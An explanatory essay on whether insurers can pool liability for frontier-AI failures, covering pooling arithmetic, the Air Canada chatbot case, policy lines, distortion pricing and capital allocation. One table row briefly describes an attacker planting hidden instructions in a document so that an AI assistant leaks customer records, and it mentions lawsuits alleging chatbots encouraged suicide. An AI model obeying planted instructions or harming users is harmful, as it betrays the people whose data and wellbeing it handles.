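# Can insurers pool frontier-AI liability when many deployments share one failure?

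## How insurers pool risk, and how AI liability reaches them

Liability insurance pays the damages and legal costs that a company owes when its work or products harm someone else. The company pays a fixed premium each year, and the insurer takes on an uncertain and possibly much larger bill. Insurers can afford to do this because they back many policies with one pool of assets, so premiums from the many policyholders with few or no claims in a given year pay for the large claims of the few.

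Companies now need this kind of cover for artificial intelligence (AI). A bank, hospital or airline that lets an AI system answer customers or act for them can be sued when the system makes a mistake, and so can the firms that built the system. Most of these systems run on a small number of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which a few companies train and sell. One defect in a model could therefore harm the customers of thousands of businesses at about the same time. If many policyholders could face claims at the same time, an insurer has to work out what premium to charge, how much capital to hold, and whether a pool of these policies would still cost less than the same policies sold one by one.

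### A pool of a thousand policies

Suppose that a thousand companies each face one chance in a hundred, every year, of a liability claim for $1 million. Each company's expected loss, meaning its average over many years, is $10,000. An insurer that charged exactly $10,000 would break even in the long run but would run short in any year with more than ten claims, so the premium, the price of the policy, has to be higher. Say it is $11,000. The extra $1,000 is the margin. (Real premiums also cover the insurer's expenses, which the example leaves out.)

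A thousand premiums bring in $11 million, enough for eleven claims. If the claims are independent, meaning that a claim on one company doesn't change the chance of a claim on another, twelve or more will arrive in about three years out of ten. In those years the insurer draws on capital, which is money investors put up to cover losses above what the insurer expected. Regulators set a minimum for this capital. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual standard in Europe and the United States is a loss that comes once in 200 years. In the example, the insurer must prepare for nineteen claims, since more than nineteen will arrive less than once in 200 years. It therefore needs $19 million, with $11 million coming from premiums and $8 million from investors. On average the investors keep the whole margin of $1 million a year, a 12.5 percent return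 on their money.

Now apply the same safety standard and the same return to smaller pools.

| Policies in the pool | Loss to prepare for | Capital per policy | Premium per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $880,000 | $120,000 |
| 100 | $4 million | $26,667 | $13,333 |
| 1,000 | $19 million | $8,000 | $11,000 |

Expected loss is $10,000 in every row, but the margin drops from $110,000 to $1,000 because each policy needs much less capital behind it. The margin here is a flat return on capital, which is about the simplest rule there is. Actuaries have subtler ones, such as distortion pricing, which gives bad outcomes extra weight before averaging.

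The saving rests on a short piece of statistics. Write σ for the standard deviation of one company's yearly loss, the usual measure of how far results stray from their average; in the example σ is about $99,500. The variance of a loss is the square of its standard deviation, and the variances of independent losses add up. So the total loss on n policies has variance nσ² and standard deviation σ√n. Dividing by n gives the average loss per policy:

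standard deviation of the average loss = σ√n ÷ n = σ/√n

The standard deviation of the average loss per policy is about $9,950 with a hundred policies and about $3,150 with a thousand. The standard deviation of the total loss rises as the pool grows, to about $3.1 million at a thousand policies. But it rises with the square root of the number of policies, while premium income rises in proportion to that number, so each policy needs a smaller buffer. The gains slow down, because an insurer needs four times as many policies to halve the uncertainty of the average.

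Adding up the variances of individual losses assumes that the losses are independent, and insurers treat independence as a condition of offering cover at all. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among six tests of whether private insurers can cover a risk. The others include a bounded maximum loss and a premium that both sides can accept.

Insurers also control what goes into the pool. A policy limit is the most the insurer will pay under one policy, usually over a year, and in the example it could be the $1 million. Limits matter to the arithmetic above because averaging stops working when one loss can be far larger than all the others combined. Trout and colleagues see this danger in AI risk if nobody restrains its worst outcomes. An exclusion removes a named kind of loss, such as damage from war, from the policy. An insurer can also buy insurance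 of its own from a reinsurer. The insurer in the example might pay a reinsurer to cover the sixteenth to the nineteenth claim of any year, and could then hold roughly half as much capital. The reinsurer pools those claims with others from other insurers and other lines (groups of policies that insurers price together, such as cyber), and it needs them to be independent for the same reason the insurer does.

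### Who is liable when an AI system does harm

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the airline gave no reductions after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, applied within the week, and got no refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

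The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a claimant to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a false or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

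Trout and colleagues classify the Air Canada case as an example of hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false statements that sound right, but the software may not have been a language model. The exchange took place in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what sort of software it was using. Air Canada's liability would have been the same whether or not the software was a language model.

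Moffatt's claim named only Air Canada, which was the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Deployers often use software from an application developer, such as Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers. The developer builds on a model trained by a model provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Sometimes one company fills more than one of these roles.

A claim against a provider is harder to win. In *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a report for the insurance industry's Geneva Association, Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) explain that a claimant must usually show that a third party suffered actual harm, that the provider either negligently breached a duty of care or breached a contract, and that the breach directly caused the harm. They add that it is still uncertain how far product liability law applies to software. A deployer that has paid damages and wants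 to recover the money from its supplier may also be limited by their contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap the company's total liability at what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Other providers offer comparable terms. The main exception is intellectual property, where several providers promise to cover their customers against claims.

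For now, much of the liability rests with deployers. Hill and Pocock, writing for the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, find that courts and regulators are moving further in that direction. But a liability cap in a provider's contract with its customer does not ordinarily bind injured third parties, and some have begun to sue providers directly. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) mentions seven families who sued chatbot developers in November 2025, alleging that the chatbots induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. Legislatures could also change the rules. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) proposes strict liability for some AI harms, under which claimants would not have to prove fault, along with compulsory insurance for certain uses.

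The allocation of liability also determines what claims an insurer would face from a defect in a model. If deployers are liable, the defect produces thousands of moderate claims across a pool of policies that the insurer may have priced as though they were independent. If the provider is liable, the same harm produces one enormous claim, most of it far above any limit the provider could buy.

### Which policies pay

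Businesses seldom have a policy with AI in its name. They have older kinds, four of which matter most for liability.

| Line | What it pays for | An AI case that could fall under it |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Bodily injury, property damage and some personal injuries arising from a company's operations or products | An AI-controlled machine injures a visitor to a factory |
| Professional liability, also known as errors and omissions (E&O), with a version for technology firms | Mistakes and negligence in professional services or technology products | A law firm files a brief with invented citations |
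| Cyber | Data breaches, ransomware and network outages, with the cost of dealing with them | An attacker plants hidden instructions in a document, and an AI assistant that processes it leaks customer records |
| Directors' and officers' (D&O) | Claims against a company's leaders for mismanagement or misleading disclosure | Shareholders sue over exaggerated statements about the company's AI |

Insurers can disagree about which type of policy covers an AI failure. In an example from Leung and colleagues, someone tampers with a data source that an AI system then uses, which one insurer may treat as a cyber intrusion and another as a technology error. Moffatt lost money but was not injured, which points towards errors and omissions cover rather than general liability. Air Canada's insurers would almost certainly have paid nothing, because policies of this kind leave the first part of any loss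 with the policyholder, and that part is usually far larger than $812.

Silent coverage arises when a policy neither names nor excludes AI, so the insurer may owe for AI losses it never priced. It is common because insurers wrote most of today's standard wordings before generative AI came into wide use, and CSIS reports general agreement that those wordings cover AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human supervision) was silent. Their lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in selling explicit cover, but it is hard to dispute that the share is large. Customers seem to rely on silent coverage. Jia and colleagues surveyed 600 people who make or influence insurance decisions in six countries and found that more than 60 percent of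 medium-sized and large firms believed they already had insurance for generative AI.

That belief may prove wrong when someone makes a claim. Leung and colleagues point out that a court or an adjuster would first have to decide whether AI was the cause of the loss, the tool that someone used to bring it about, the product that failed, or mere background. Some insurers have begun to settle the matter by adding exclusions. Silent exposure is a more basic problem for pooling because insurers hold no margin or capital against it. An insurer that does not know which of its policyholders use AI, or whose models they use, cannot tell how many policies in the table above would belong to the same pool.

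### Three sizes of loss

Most AI claims will be everyday ones, such as wrong refunds, leaked data, deleted code, or poor financial advice, but everyday claims can be large. Besides the $812 in Moffatt's case, CSIS lists $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to a fraud using faked images of its executives, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by Anthropic. An underwriter can hardly estimate the average claim when the range is this wide. Still, each of these losses fell on a single company, and a pool can absorb such losses if it has enough policies and sensible limits, and if one claim doesn't tend to bring others with it.

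A shared failure is different in kind because one cause produces claims on many AI deployments at about the same time. If ten thousand businesses used chatbots built on one faulty model, and each owed a hundred customers what Air Canada owed Moffatt in damages, each business would owe only about $65,000. Together they would owe about $650 million, which is in the range that insurers class as a catastrophe. CSIS quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that the market cannot afford a provider's mistake that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. The nearest precedent, which did not involve AI, came in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Trout and colleagues cite estimates of American losses in the tens of billions of dollars, and they expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI failures on that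 scale.

As a rule of thumb, Trout and colleagues expect almost no private cover for losses above roughly $50 billion. Such societal-scale losses could come from an AI-enabled biological attack or the loss of human control over an AI system. For comparison, they put American losses at about $150 billion from the attacks of 11 September 2001 and about $20 trillion from COVID-19. These totals measure damage to the whole economy, and a liability insurer would owe only the part for which a policyholder was both legally responsible and insured. Even so, the sums far exceed what private insurers and reinsurers can commit to one line of insurance. Trout and colleagues think that private companies could sell the first layer of such cover (a layer is the part of a loss between two amounts) and that governments would have to supply most of the rest.

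## Pricing theory: when pooling lowers the premium

In the thousand-policy example, the premium fell as the pool grew. Most financial models of insurance since the 1970s allow no such saving because they assume a perfect market, in which anyone can buy or sell any risk at a single price with no trading costs.

### Linear pricing

In a perfect market, pricing is linear, meaning that joint cover for a pool costs exactly as much as separate covers for its members. Suppose cover for one company sold for $100,000 and joint cover for two companies sold for $150,000. A trader could sell two separate covers for $200,000, buy the joint cover for $150,000 and keep $50,000 at no risk, because the joint cover would pay for every claim. Other traders would do the same until the gap closed. Linear pricing holds however the losses depend on one another, because every price is an expected loss under the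 same set of adjusted probabilities, and the expectation of a sum always equals the sum of the expectations.

A linear price can still include a margin above expected loss. In the thousand-company example, an insurer that charges one and a half times expected loss would charge $15,000 per policy. It would charge the same if all the companies ran on one model and could only fail together, even though it would then face $1 billion in claims in one year out of a hundred.

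Major and Mildenhall (2020), in *Pricing and Capital Allocation for Multiline Insurance Firms*, point out that insurers have no role under linear pricing, where investors charge the same for a pool as for its parts combined. Holding capital inside an insurance company costs money, through taxes, regulation and conflicts of interest between managers and owners. Under linear pricing, policyholders bear these costs and get nothing in return, so they would do better to buy protection directly from investors. Some earlier models kept insurers in business by assuming that policyholders cannot buy from investors directly, an explanation that Major and Mildenhall call "somewhat unsatisfactory". They instead drop the assumption of a perfect market and price with a distortion.

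### Distortion pricing, layer by layer

For a loss X, let S(x) be the chance that the loss exceeds x. The area under the curve S is the expected loss. A distortion price raises the curve before measuring the area:

price of X = ∫₀^∞ g(S(x)) dx

The distortion g maps one probability to another. It increases from g(0) = 0 to g(1) = 1 and is concave, meaning its slope never rises. Such a curve cannot fall below the diagonal, so g(s) is at least s and the margin is never negative. If g(s) = s, the price is the expected loss and the margin is zero.

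Actuaries use several families of distortion. The proportional hazard distortion is g(s) = s^r, with r between 0 and 1; r = ½ gives the square root. The Wang transform is g(s) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + λ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, or bell curve. It converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, shifts that position by λ towards worse outcomes, and converts it back.

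The formula is easier to read if we divide the loss into layers $1 wide. The insurer pays the dollar in the layer at x if the total loss exceeds x, which happens with probability s = S(x). The layer's expected loss is therefore s, and its premium is g(s). The insurer must hold the whole dollar in advance, so investors supply the 1 − g(s) that the premium doesn't cover, and they earn the margin g(s) − s on that capital. When g(s) = √s, the return on capital, (g(s) − s)/(1 − g(s)), simplifies to √s.

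| Chance that losses reach the layer | Premium per $1 | Capital per $1 | Return on capital | Premium as a multiple of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | $0.50 | $0.50 | 50 percent | 2 |
| 1 percent | $0.10 | $0.90 | 10 percent | 10 |
| 0.01 percent | $0.01 | $0.99 | 1 percent | 100 |

Capital in the remote layers earns a lower return because investors will probably get it back, but the premium for those layers is a much larger multiple of expected loss. The usual industry method, which the thousand-policy example used, applies one rate of return to all capital.

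The square root keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is a steep distortion. *Distortions and Spectral Risk Measures*, a page of documentation for the actuarial software aggregate, fits the proportional hazard and Wang families to a small book of commercial motor insurance so that each gives investors a 10 percent return. The fitted values are r ≈ 0.69 for the proportional hazard and λ ≈ 0.44 for Wang. The two distortions therefore produce the same total premium for the book, but they price remote layers differently. For a layer that losses reach once in 10,000 years, the proportional hazard price is more than three times the Wang price. A large shared failure of AI systems would fall in such remote layers, so an insurer can't assume that a distortion suited to its ordinary business will also suit this risk.

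### Two policies, then a thousand

A policy that pays $1 million with a probability of 1 percent has an expected loss of $10,000. Under the square-root rule, it costs √0.01 × $1 million = $100,000 on its own.

If two such policies are pooled and their claims are independent, the probability of at least one claim is 0.0199 and the probability of two is 0.0001. The premium is √0.0199 = 0.141 for the first unit of loss and √0.0001 = 0.01 for the second, so the pool's premium is 0.151, or about 0.076 per policy. If instead one failure always hits both companies, the pool has a 1 percent chance of losing 2 units. The premium for each unit is then 0.10, and the pool's premium is 0.20.

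| Policies in the pool | Price of each if claims are independent | Price of each if all claims arrive together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.10 |

In a pool of a thousand policies with independent claims, each policy costs about $12,400, close to the $11,000 calculated with a flat return on capital. If all claims arrive together, each policy costs $100,000 regardless of the pool's size.

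Two properties of distortion prices produce these columns. Subadditivity means that a pool's premium is never more than the sum of the separate premiums. Comonotonic additivity means that it equals that sum when the losses are comonotonic. *Risk capital allocation and cooperative pricing of insurance liabilities* (Tsanakas and Barnett, 2003) defines two losses as comonotonic if both are non-decreasing functions of a single random variable. The variable could be the severity of a defect in one AI model, if each deployer's liability depended only on that severity and never fell as it rose. Comonotonicity is a much stronger condition than correlation. Deployers also make separate mistakes with their own data and staff, so a real pool will usually fall between the two columns.

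Distortion pricing therefore removes the diversification benefit only when losses are comonotonic. Linear pricing removes it however the losses depend on each other.

The distortion price is equivalently the highest expected loss under any alternative set of probabilities that gives no event of estimated probability s more than g(s), which shows where the saving comes from. Under the square root, a claim on one company with an estimated probability of 1 percent can have a probability of up to 10 percent. But with two independent policies, the probability of at least one claim cannot exceed 14.1 percent, and the probability of two claims cannot exceed 1 percent. The probabilities of the two companies' claims always add up to the sum of those two figures, so they can total at most 15.1 percent and cannot both be 10 percent. When the losses are comonotonic, one set of probabilities is the worst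 for every policy, and the saving disappears.

Under a comonotonic additive risk measure, pooling identical policies that all pay out together neither lowers nor raises the premium per policy. The premium for a thousand such policies is a thousand times the premium for one, although a $1 billion loss may do an insurer far more than a thousand times the damage of a $1 million loss. Tsanakas (2007), in *Risk measures and economic capital for (re)insurers*, reports that other researchers have criticised this class of measures for being insensitive to the accumulation of large dependent risks.

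One alternative is the exponential premium principle, an older actuarial rule that sets the price at (1/a) ln E[e^(aX)], where a increases with the insurer's aversion to risk. If a is about 3.88, a single policy again costs 0.10. Two identical policies then cost 0.82, and a hundred cost almost 99, nearly the most they could pay out. But two independent policies cost 0.20, so pooling independent risks doesn't lower the premium per policy. The rule might capture an insurer's dread of one enormous AI loss, but it can't explain why the insurer pools policies.

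### How the members share the saving

If a pool costs less than its parts, somebody has to decide which members benefit. Major and Mildenhall divide the premium by a rule they call the natural allocation. When the pool can pay every claim in full, line i pays

Pᵢ = E[Xᵢ g′(S(X))]

Here Xᵢ is the line's own loss, X is the pool's total loss, and g′ is the slope of g, which acts as a weight. Under the square root, this weight is about ½ in the pool's best years and 5 in a year so bad that only 1 percent are worse. A line whose claims tend to arrive in the pool's bad years therefore pays more than a line with the same expected loss whose claims arrive in ordinary years. Tsanakas and Barnett had derived the same formula from cooperative game theory, by looking for a division of costs under which no group of members could save money by leaving to form its own pool.

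If an insurer's lines are independent and the insurer never defaults, each line's premium is at least its expected loss and at most its stand-alone price (Major and Mildenhall, Proposition 2).

The upper limit holds because the pool prices every line with the same set of pessimistic probabilities, the one that gives the highest expected total loss. A line's stand-alone price is its highest expected loss under any allowed set, including that one, so its price in the pool cannot be higher.

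The lower limit on a line's contribution is its expected loss, as a pool of two lines with independent losses X₁ and X₂ shows. Adding X₂ to X₁ makes the total at least as risky as adding a fixed payment equal to the average of X₂. A distortion price is never lower for a riskier total, and a fixed payment raises the price by exactly its own amount, so the pool must cost at least the stand-alone price of X₁ plus the expected loss of X₂. Because the first line contributes no more than its stand-alone price, the second must contribute at least its expected loss.

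The upper limit also holds for dependent lines, but the lower limit may not. A line with low losses when the others have high losses can get a discount that puts its premium below its expected loss. The risk of insurer default can also push a premium below the lower limit, even when the lines are independent.

The proposition does not guarantee that each line gets an equal share of the saving. Major and Mildenhall give an example with two independent lines, priced with the square root. One line loses 0, 9 or 10, and the other loses 0, 1 or 90, in each case with probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter. Alone, the lines would cost 6.86 and 45.21. In the pool, they cost 6.20 and 45.18. The steadier line gets nearly all of the saving because the pool's bad years are the volatile line's bad years, and adding a little steady business does not change them. For the same reason, pooling catastrophic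 AI cover with a modest book of motor policies would do little to lower the premium for the AI cover.

### Should diversifiable risk earn a margin?

Each policyholder in the independent pool of a thousand still pays about 24 percent more than their expected loss. Investors who held small shares in many such pools would run almost no risk from any one of them, so it is not obvious why they should earn anything for bearing it.

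Ambiguity is the first of two reasons that Major and Mildenhall give. They compare insurance to a bet on a horse race, where nobody knows the true odds, unlike in roulette. Investors might write a roulette bet at cost, but they dislike unknown odds and want a margin for accepting them. On this view, pooling lowers the premium because a large pool of independent risks has steadier results, which investors find easier to believe.

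The other reason is the winner's curse. Suppose that a policy's expected loss is $10,000 and that each of three insurers, working separately, is equally likely to estimate it at $8,000 or $12,000. The estimates are right on average, but the customer picks the lowest quote, and seven times out of eight at least one insurer will estimate $8,000. If they all quote their estimates, the winning quote averages $8,500, which is $1,500 less than the expected loss. Each insurer must therefore add $1,500 to break even, which raises the quotes without creating an expected profit. The addition grows with the spread of the estimates, so it could be large for AI liability, where known claims and settlements run from $812 to $1.5 billion.

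The argument from ambiguity has a weak point that matters for AI. Pooling averages out the luck of individual companies, but not an error in the estimated claim rate that affects every policy. Suppose underwriters see a 90 percent chance that the true rate is 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 9.1 percent. The average is still 1 percent, and a single policy still costs 0.10 under the square root. If the rate were known to be 1 percent, the price of each policy would approach 0.01 as the pool grew, but with this uncertainty it never drops below about 0.03. Uncertainty about the shared rate makes claims dependent even if they would be independent were the rate known. Major and Mildenhall say that their conclusions about pooling fail for dependent risks and give catastrophes as the example, but new technologies are another.

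In standard financial theory, competition should eliminate any reward for bearing diversifiable risk. This can remain true when firms evaluate risk using distorted probabilities. *Competitive Equilibria with Distortion Risk Measures* (Boonen, 2015) studies such firms when they trade freely. They pool away firm-specific risk, and the market pays only for the systematic risk that remains. Tsanakas reaches a similar result in *Risk exchange with distorted probabilities*. After trading, each firm's position depends only on the total risk in the market, and prices are linear even though the firms' preferences are not. Even if every insurer evaluates risk with a distortion, that distortion may therefore not describe market prices.

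But insurance does not trade freely. De Waegenaere, Kast and Lapied (1996), in *Non-Linear Asset Valuation on Markets with Frictions*, model a market in which everyone must trade through a dealer, who sells at one price and buys at a lower one. The dealer discounts a portfolio whose parts hedge each other, but not one whose parts are comonotonic. They prove that this market has an equilibrium, with prices that have the same mathematical form as distortion prices but are more general. Major and Mildenhall rely on a later paper by the same three economists for the result that distortion prices in particular are consistent with equilibrium.

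The gap between buying and selling prices also means that the trader who hoped to make $50,000 would lose money. Under the square root, cover for one company costs 0.10 to buy, but anyone selling that cover to the dealer gets only 1 − √0.99, or about 0.005. A trader who bought the joint cover for 0.151 and sold the two parts would receive about 0.01, a loss of about 0.14.

These results show that a market can sustain a charge for diversifiable risk, but the charge may be inefficient. In a small example by De Waegenaere and colleagues, many equilibria are possible, and in every one with a dealer's spread, a different division of goods could make someone better off without making anyone worse off. In practice, the size of the charge will depend on how cheaply insurers and investors can transfer AI risks to one another. The two sides of the pricing debate disagree much less about shared failures,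 because pooling cannot remove them. An investor who refuses to pay for diversifiable risk would still expect a margin for bearing a failure that hits the whole market.

### A caveat about trading costs

Distortion pricing thus requires trading costs on every risky asset. Castagnoli, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004), in *Choquet Insurance Pricing*, proved that if prices depend only on the probabilities of the possible payoffs, and even one risky asset trades without a bid-ask spread, then every price in the market equals the expected payoff.

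The main step is short when prices come from a distortion g. Suppose that cover against some event with probability s, strictly between 0 and 1, has the same buying and selling price. The buying price is g(s) and the selling price is 1 − g(1 − s), so g(s) + g(1 − s) = 1. Because g never falls below the diagonal, g(s) ≥ s and g(1 − s) ≥ 1 − s. The two can add up to 1 only if both are equalities, so g touches the diagonal at s. A concave curve that meets the diagonal at both ends and at a point in between must lie on it throughout, so g(p) = p for every probability p and every margin is zero.

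*Law-invariant functionals that collapse to the mean* (Bellini, Koch-Medina and colleagues, 2020) extended the result to a much wider class of convex pricing rules and to losses with no upper bound. *A unifying perspective on the collapse to the mean for law-invariant functionals* (Liebrich, 2026) derives most of the known versions of it from one argument that does not need convexity.

Because shares in large companies trade with tiny spreads, no single distortion can price both the stock market and insurance, although some actuaries around 2000 hoped one could. The usual solution, according to Bellini and colleagues, is to restrict pricing based on probabilities alone to pure insurance risks, which are those unconnected with financial markets. Car accidents fit that description, but it is less clear that AI liability does. A defect serious enough to bring claims against thousands of businesses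 would probably also lower the share price of the model's provider or its backers. Investors could hedge part of the liability by selling those shares short, and the price of the insurance would then depend on share prices too.

### When the cause of the loss matters

The collapse depends on law invariance, the assumption that two losses with the same probability distribution have the same price, whatever causes them. Major and Mildenhall use this assumption to divide capital among lines. If a layer's price depends only on the chance that losses reach it, every line must earn the same return within that layer.

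Under law invariance, a policy that pays 1 if a hurricane strikes and one that pays 1 if an AI system fails both cost 0.10 if each event has a 1 percent probability. But the hurricane estimate comes from independent catastrophe models that investors trust. Major and Mildenhall note that most lines have no such models, and AI liability, with only a few years of claims, probably lacks them too. If investors want a margin because they distrust the estimated probability, they should want a larger one for the AI policy. Major and Mildenhall use this distrust to explain the margin, but their formula doesn't account for how it varies with the cause of the loss.

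An underwriter could raise the formula's price to 0.141 by increasing the estimated chance of an AI failure from 1 to 2 percent, but would then be using an estimate they don't believe. Giving AI its own steeper distortion, such as s^0.4, would raise the price to 0.158, but returns within a layer would then differ between lines, and the method of dividing capital would no longer work as it stands.

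It is cleaner to drop law invariance and set the pessimistic probability of each event directly, instead of deriving it from the estimate through a single function g. Tsanakas explains that prices built this way can keep both subadditivity and comonotonic additivity, so pooling may still lower the premium but saves nothing when all losses rise and fall together. The caveat about trading costs also becomes less severe, because according to Castagnoli and colleagues, an asset without a spread then forces the collapse only if it is "fully revealing". This means roughly that investors could infer the full state of the world from its payoff, which isn't true of ordinary shares. The disadvantage is that somebody has to choose many numbers instead of one curve.

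With that freedom, investors can also doubt whether the losses are independent. The earlier pool of two policies cost 0.151, made up of 0.141 for the possibility of at least one claim and 0.01 for the possibility of two. If both companies use AI systems that the insurer believes are unrelated, investors might accept the 1 percent estimate for each claim but suspect that the systems share a component nobody has found. They might then raise the pessimistic probability of two claims from 1 percent to 5 percent and change nothing else. The pool would then cost 0.191, close to the 0.20 charged for two policies that always fail together, even though the estimated chance of each claim is unchanged.

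## Capital theory: who pays when the insurer can run out of money

The prices in the last section assume that the insurer pays every claim in full. Real insurers have limited liability, so their owners can lose only the money they put in. If an insurer starts the year with assets a, made up of premiums and the owners' capital, and the year's claims total X, it pays the smaller of the two, min(X, a). Policyholders bear any shortfall, and the owners keep anything left over.

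Myers and Read (2001), in *Capital Allocation for Insurance Companies*, treat the shortfall as an option held by the insurer's owners. If claims exceed the insurer's assets, the owners can surrender the assets and leave the remaining claims unpaid. The present value of this option is the default value. Unless somebody guarantees the claims, customers should pay that much less for their policies.

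Under distortion pricing, the insurer funds only the layers up to a, so the pool's price is the same integral as before, stopped at a:

price of the pool = ∫₀ᵃ g(S(x)) dx

Dividing this price among the lines is harder, because what one line collects now depends on the claims of all the others.

### Equal priority

The usual rule for an insolvent insurer is equal priority, under which every claimant gets the same fraction of the claim. Line i receives

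Xᵢ(a) = Xᵢ · min(X, a) / X

The rule is "universal in insurance regulation", according to *Pricing and allocation*, a chapter of Major and Mildenhall's *Introduction to Capital Modeling and Portfolio Management* (2025).

Pooling can move money between lines, as an example in Major and Mildenhall's earlier paper shows. One line is certain to lose 1,000. The other also loses 1,000 on average, but its losses are volatile and skewed, with a standard deviation of 2,000. The insurer holds enough assets to pay in full in nine years out of ten. On its own, the certain line would need assets of 1,000, and its policyholders would always be paid in full. The volatile line would need 2,272, and its policyholders would recover 732.3 on average. If the insurer pools the two lines and their assets, the average recovery falls to 967.5 for the certain line and rises to 764.8 for the volatile line, a transfer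 of 32.5 from the first to the second.

The transfer happens in years when claims exceed the pool's assets. If the volatile line loses 5,544, total claims are twice the pool's assets of 3,272, so the pool pays half of each claim. The certain line collects 500 instead of 1,000, and the volatile line collects 500 more than it would have alone. One default in ten years is a weak standard, and if the insurer defaulted only once in 200 years, the expected transfer would be less than 1.5.

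Boonen (2016), in *Equilibrium recoveries in insurance markets with limited liability*, examines which rule for dividing an insolvent insurer's assets would emerge from the market. Ideally, policyholders would pool all their losses, but that would require a levy after the event on those who had lost little. If nobody can enforce the levy, the result is the constrained equal loss rule, under which every claimant loses the same dollar amount, up to the full value of their claim. Suppose an insurer with $500 owes $100 to one claimant and $900 to another. Equal priority pays them $50 and $450, while the constrained equal loss rule pays them nothing and $500. The rest of this section assumes equal priority.

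### Dividing the premium among the lines

In this invented example, an insurer owes exactly $100 million in motor claims every year. Its AI line usually has no claims, but there is a 1 percent chance of a shared failure that produces $900 million in claims. The insurer has $500 million in assets and sets prices with the square-root distortion. In a failure year, claims total $1 billion, so each claimant receives half of what they are owed.

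The natural allocation starts with κ, a line's expected loss given the pool's total loss:

κᵢ(x) = E[Xᵢ | X = x]

For motor, κ is $100 million whatever the total is. For the AI line, κ is zero when the total is $100 million, and $900 million when the total is $1 billion.

The next step is to find the line's share of each layer. When losses reach the dollar of assets at x, they use it up, and equal priority gives line i the fraction Xᵢ/X of it. The average of that fraction, over all the years in which losses reach the layer, is

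αᵢ(x) = E[Xᵢ/X | X > x] = E[κᵢ(X)/X | X > x]

Multiplying αᵢ(x) by S(x), the chance that losses reach the layer, gives the line's expected loss in that layer. The sum over all layers from 0 to a is the line's expected payment under equal priority, because each year the insurer pays min(X, a) in total and the line receives a fraction Xᵢ/X of it.

To find the premium, the insurer repeats the calculation with distorted probabilities, which weight each outcome by g′(S(X)) as in the last section. If E* is an expectation under those probabilities, the line's share is

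βᵢ(x) = E*[Xᵢ/X | X > x]

The distorted chance that losses reach the layer is g(S(x)), so the line's premium for that layer is βᵢ(x)g(S(x)). Subtracting the expected loss leaves the margin:

Mᵢ(x) = βᵢ(x)g(S(x)) − αᵢ(x)S(x)

Here are the results for the motor and AI lines, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| | Layer from 0 to 100 | Layer from 100 to 500 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that losses reach the layer, S | 1 | 0.01 | |
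| Distorted chance, g(S) | 1 | 0.1 | |
| Motor's share, α | 0.991 | 0.1 | |
| Motor's share after distortion, β | 0.91 | 0.1 | |
| Motor's expected payment | 99.1 | 0.4 | 99.5 |
| Motor's premium | 91 | 4 | 95 |
| Motor's margin | −8.1 | 3.6 | −4.5 |
| AI line's expected payment | 0.9 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| AI line's premium | 9 | 36 | 45 |
| AI line's margin | 8.1 | 32.4 | 40.5 |

In the bottom layer, α is 0.991 because motor has all the claims in 99 years out of 100 and a tenth of them in the remaining year. The distortion raises the chance of a failure year from 1 percent to 10 percent, which lowers motor's share to 0.91.

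None of these steps assumes the lines are independent. They do rely on law invariance, which lets the distortion change the odds of each total but not the mix of claims behind a given total, so κ stays the same. The insurer therefore needs one curve for each line instead of the joint distribution of all the lines. Major and Mildenhall suggest estimating the curves from past data by regression. For AI liability, the important part of each curve is at totals no insurer has yet experienced, so that part would have to come from a model.

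### Why a safe line can have a negative margin

The motor policyholders pay $95 million and can expect to collect $99.5 million, so the margin on their line is negative. Proposition 2, from the last section, guarantees every independent line a margin of at least zero, but it assumes that the insurer never defaults. With finite assets, a line receives Xᵢ(a) instead of Xᵢ, and these payments depend on one another even if the claims don't. Motor claims are always $100 million, which makes them independent of the AI line's claims, but the payments fall to $50 million if the AI line fails. With assets of $1 billion, the insurer could always pay and motor's premium would be exactly $100 million.

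The discount compensates the motor policyholders for taking on risk. On their own, they could fund their claims entirely from premiums and would face no risk of default. In the pool, they have a 1 percent chance of losing $50 million to the AI policyholders. An investor who sold $50 million of cover against the AI failure would face the same risk and, under the square-root rule, would charge 10 cents per dollar, or $5 million. The motor policyholders get that $5 million off their premiums. Their expected loss is only $0.5 million, so they gain $4.5 million on average. The price is fair within the model, but people buy motor insurance to get rid of risk, and few would know that they had taken on the AI policyholders' risk.

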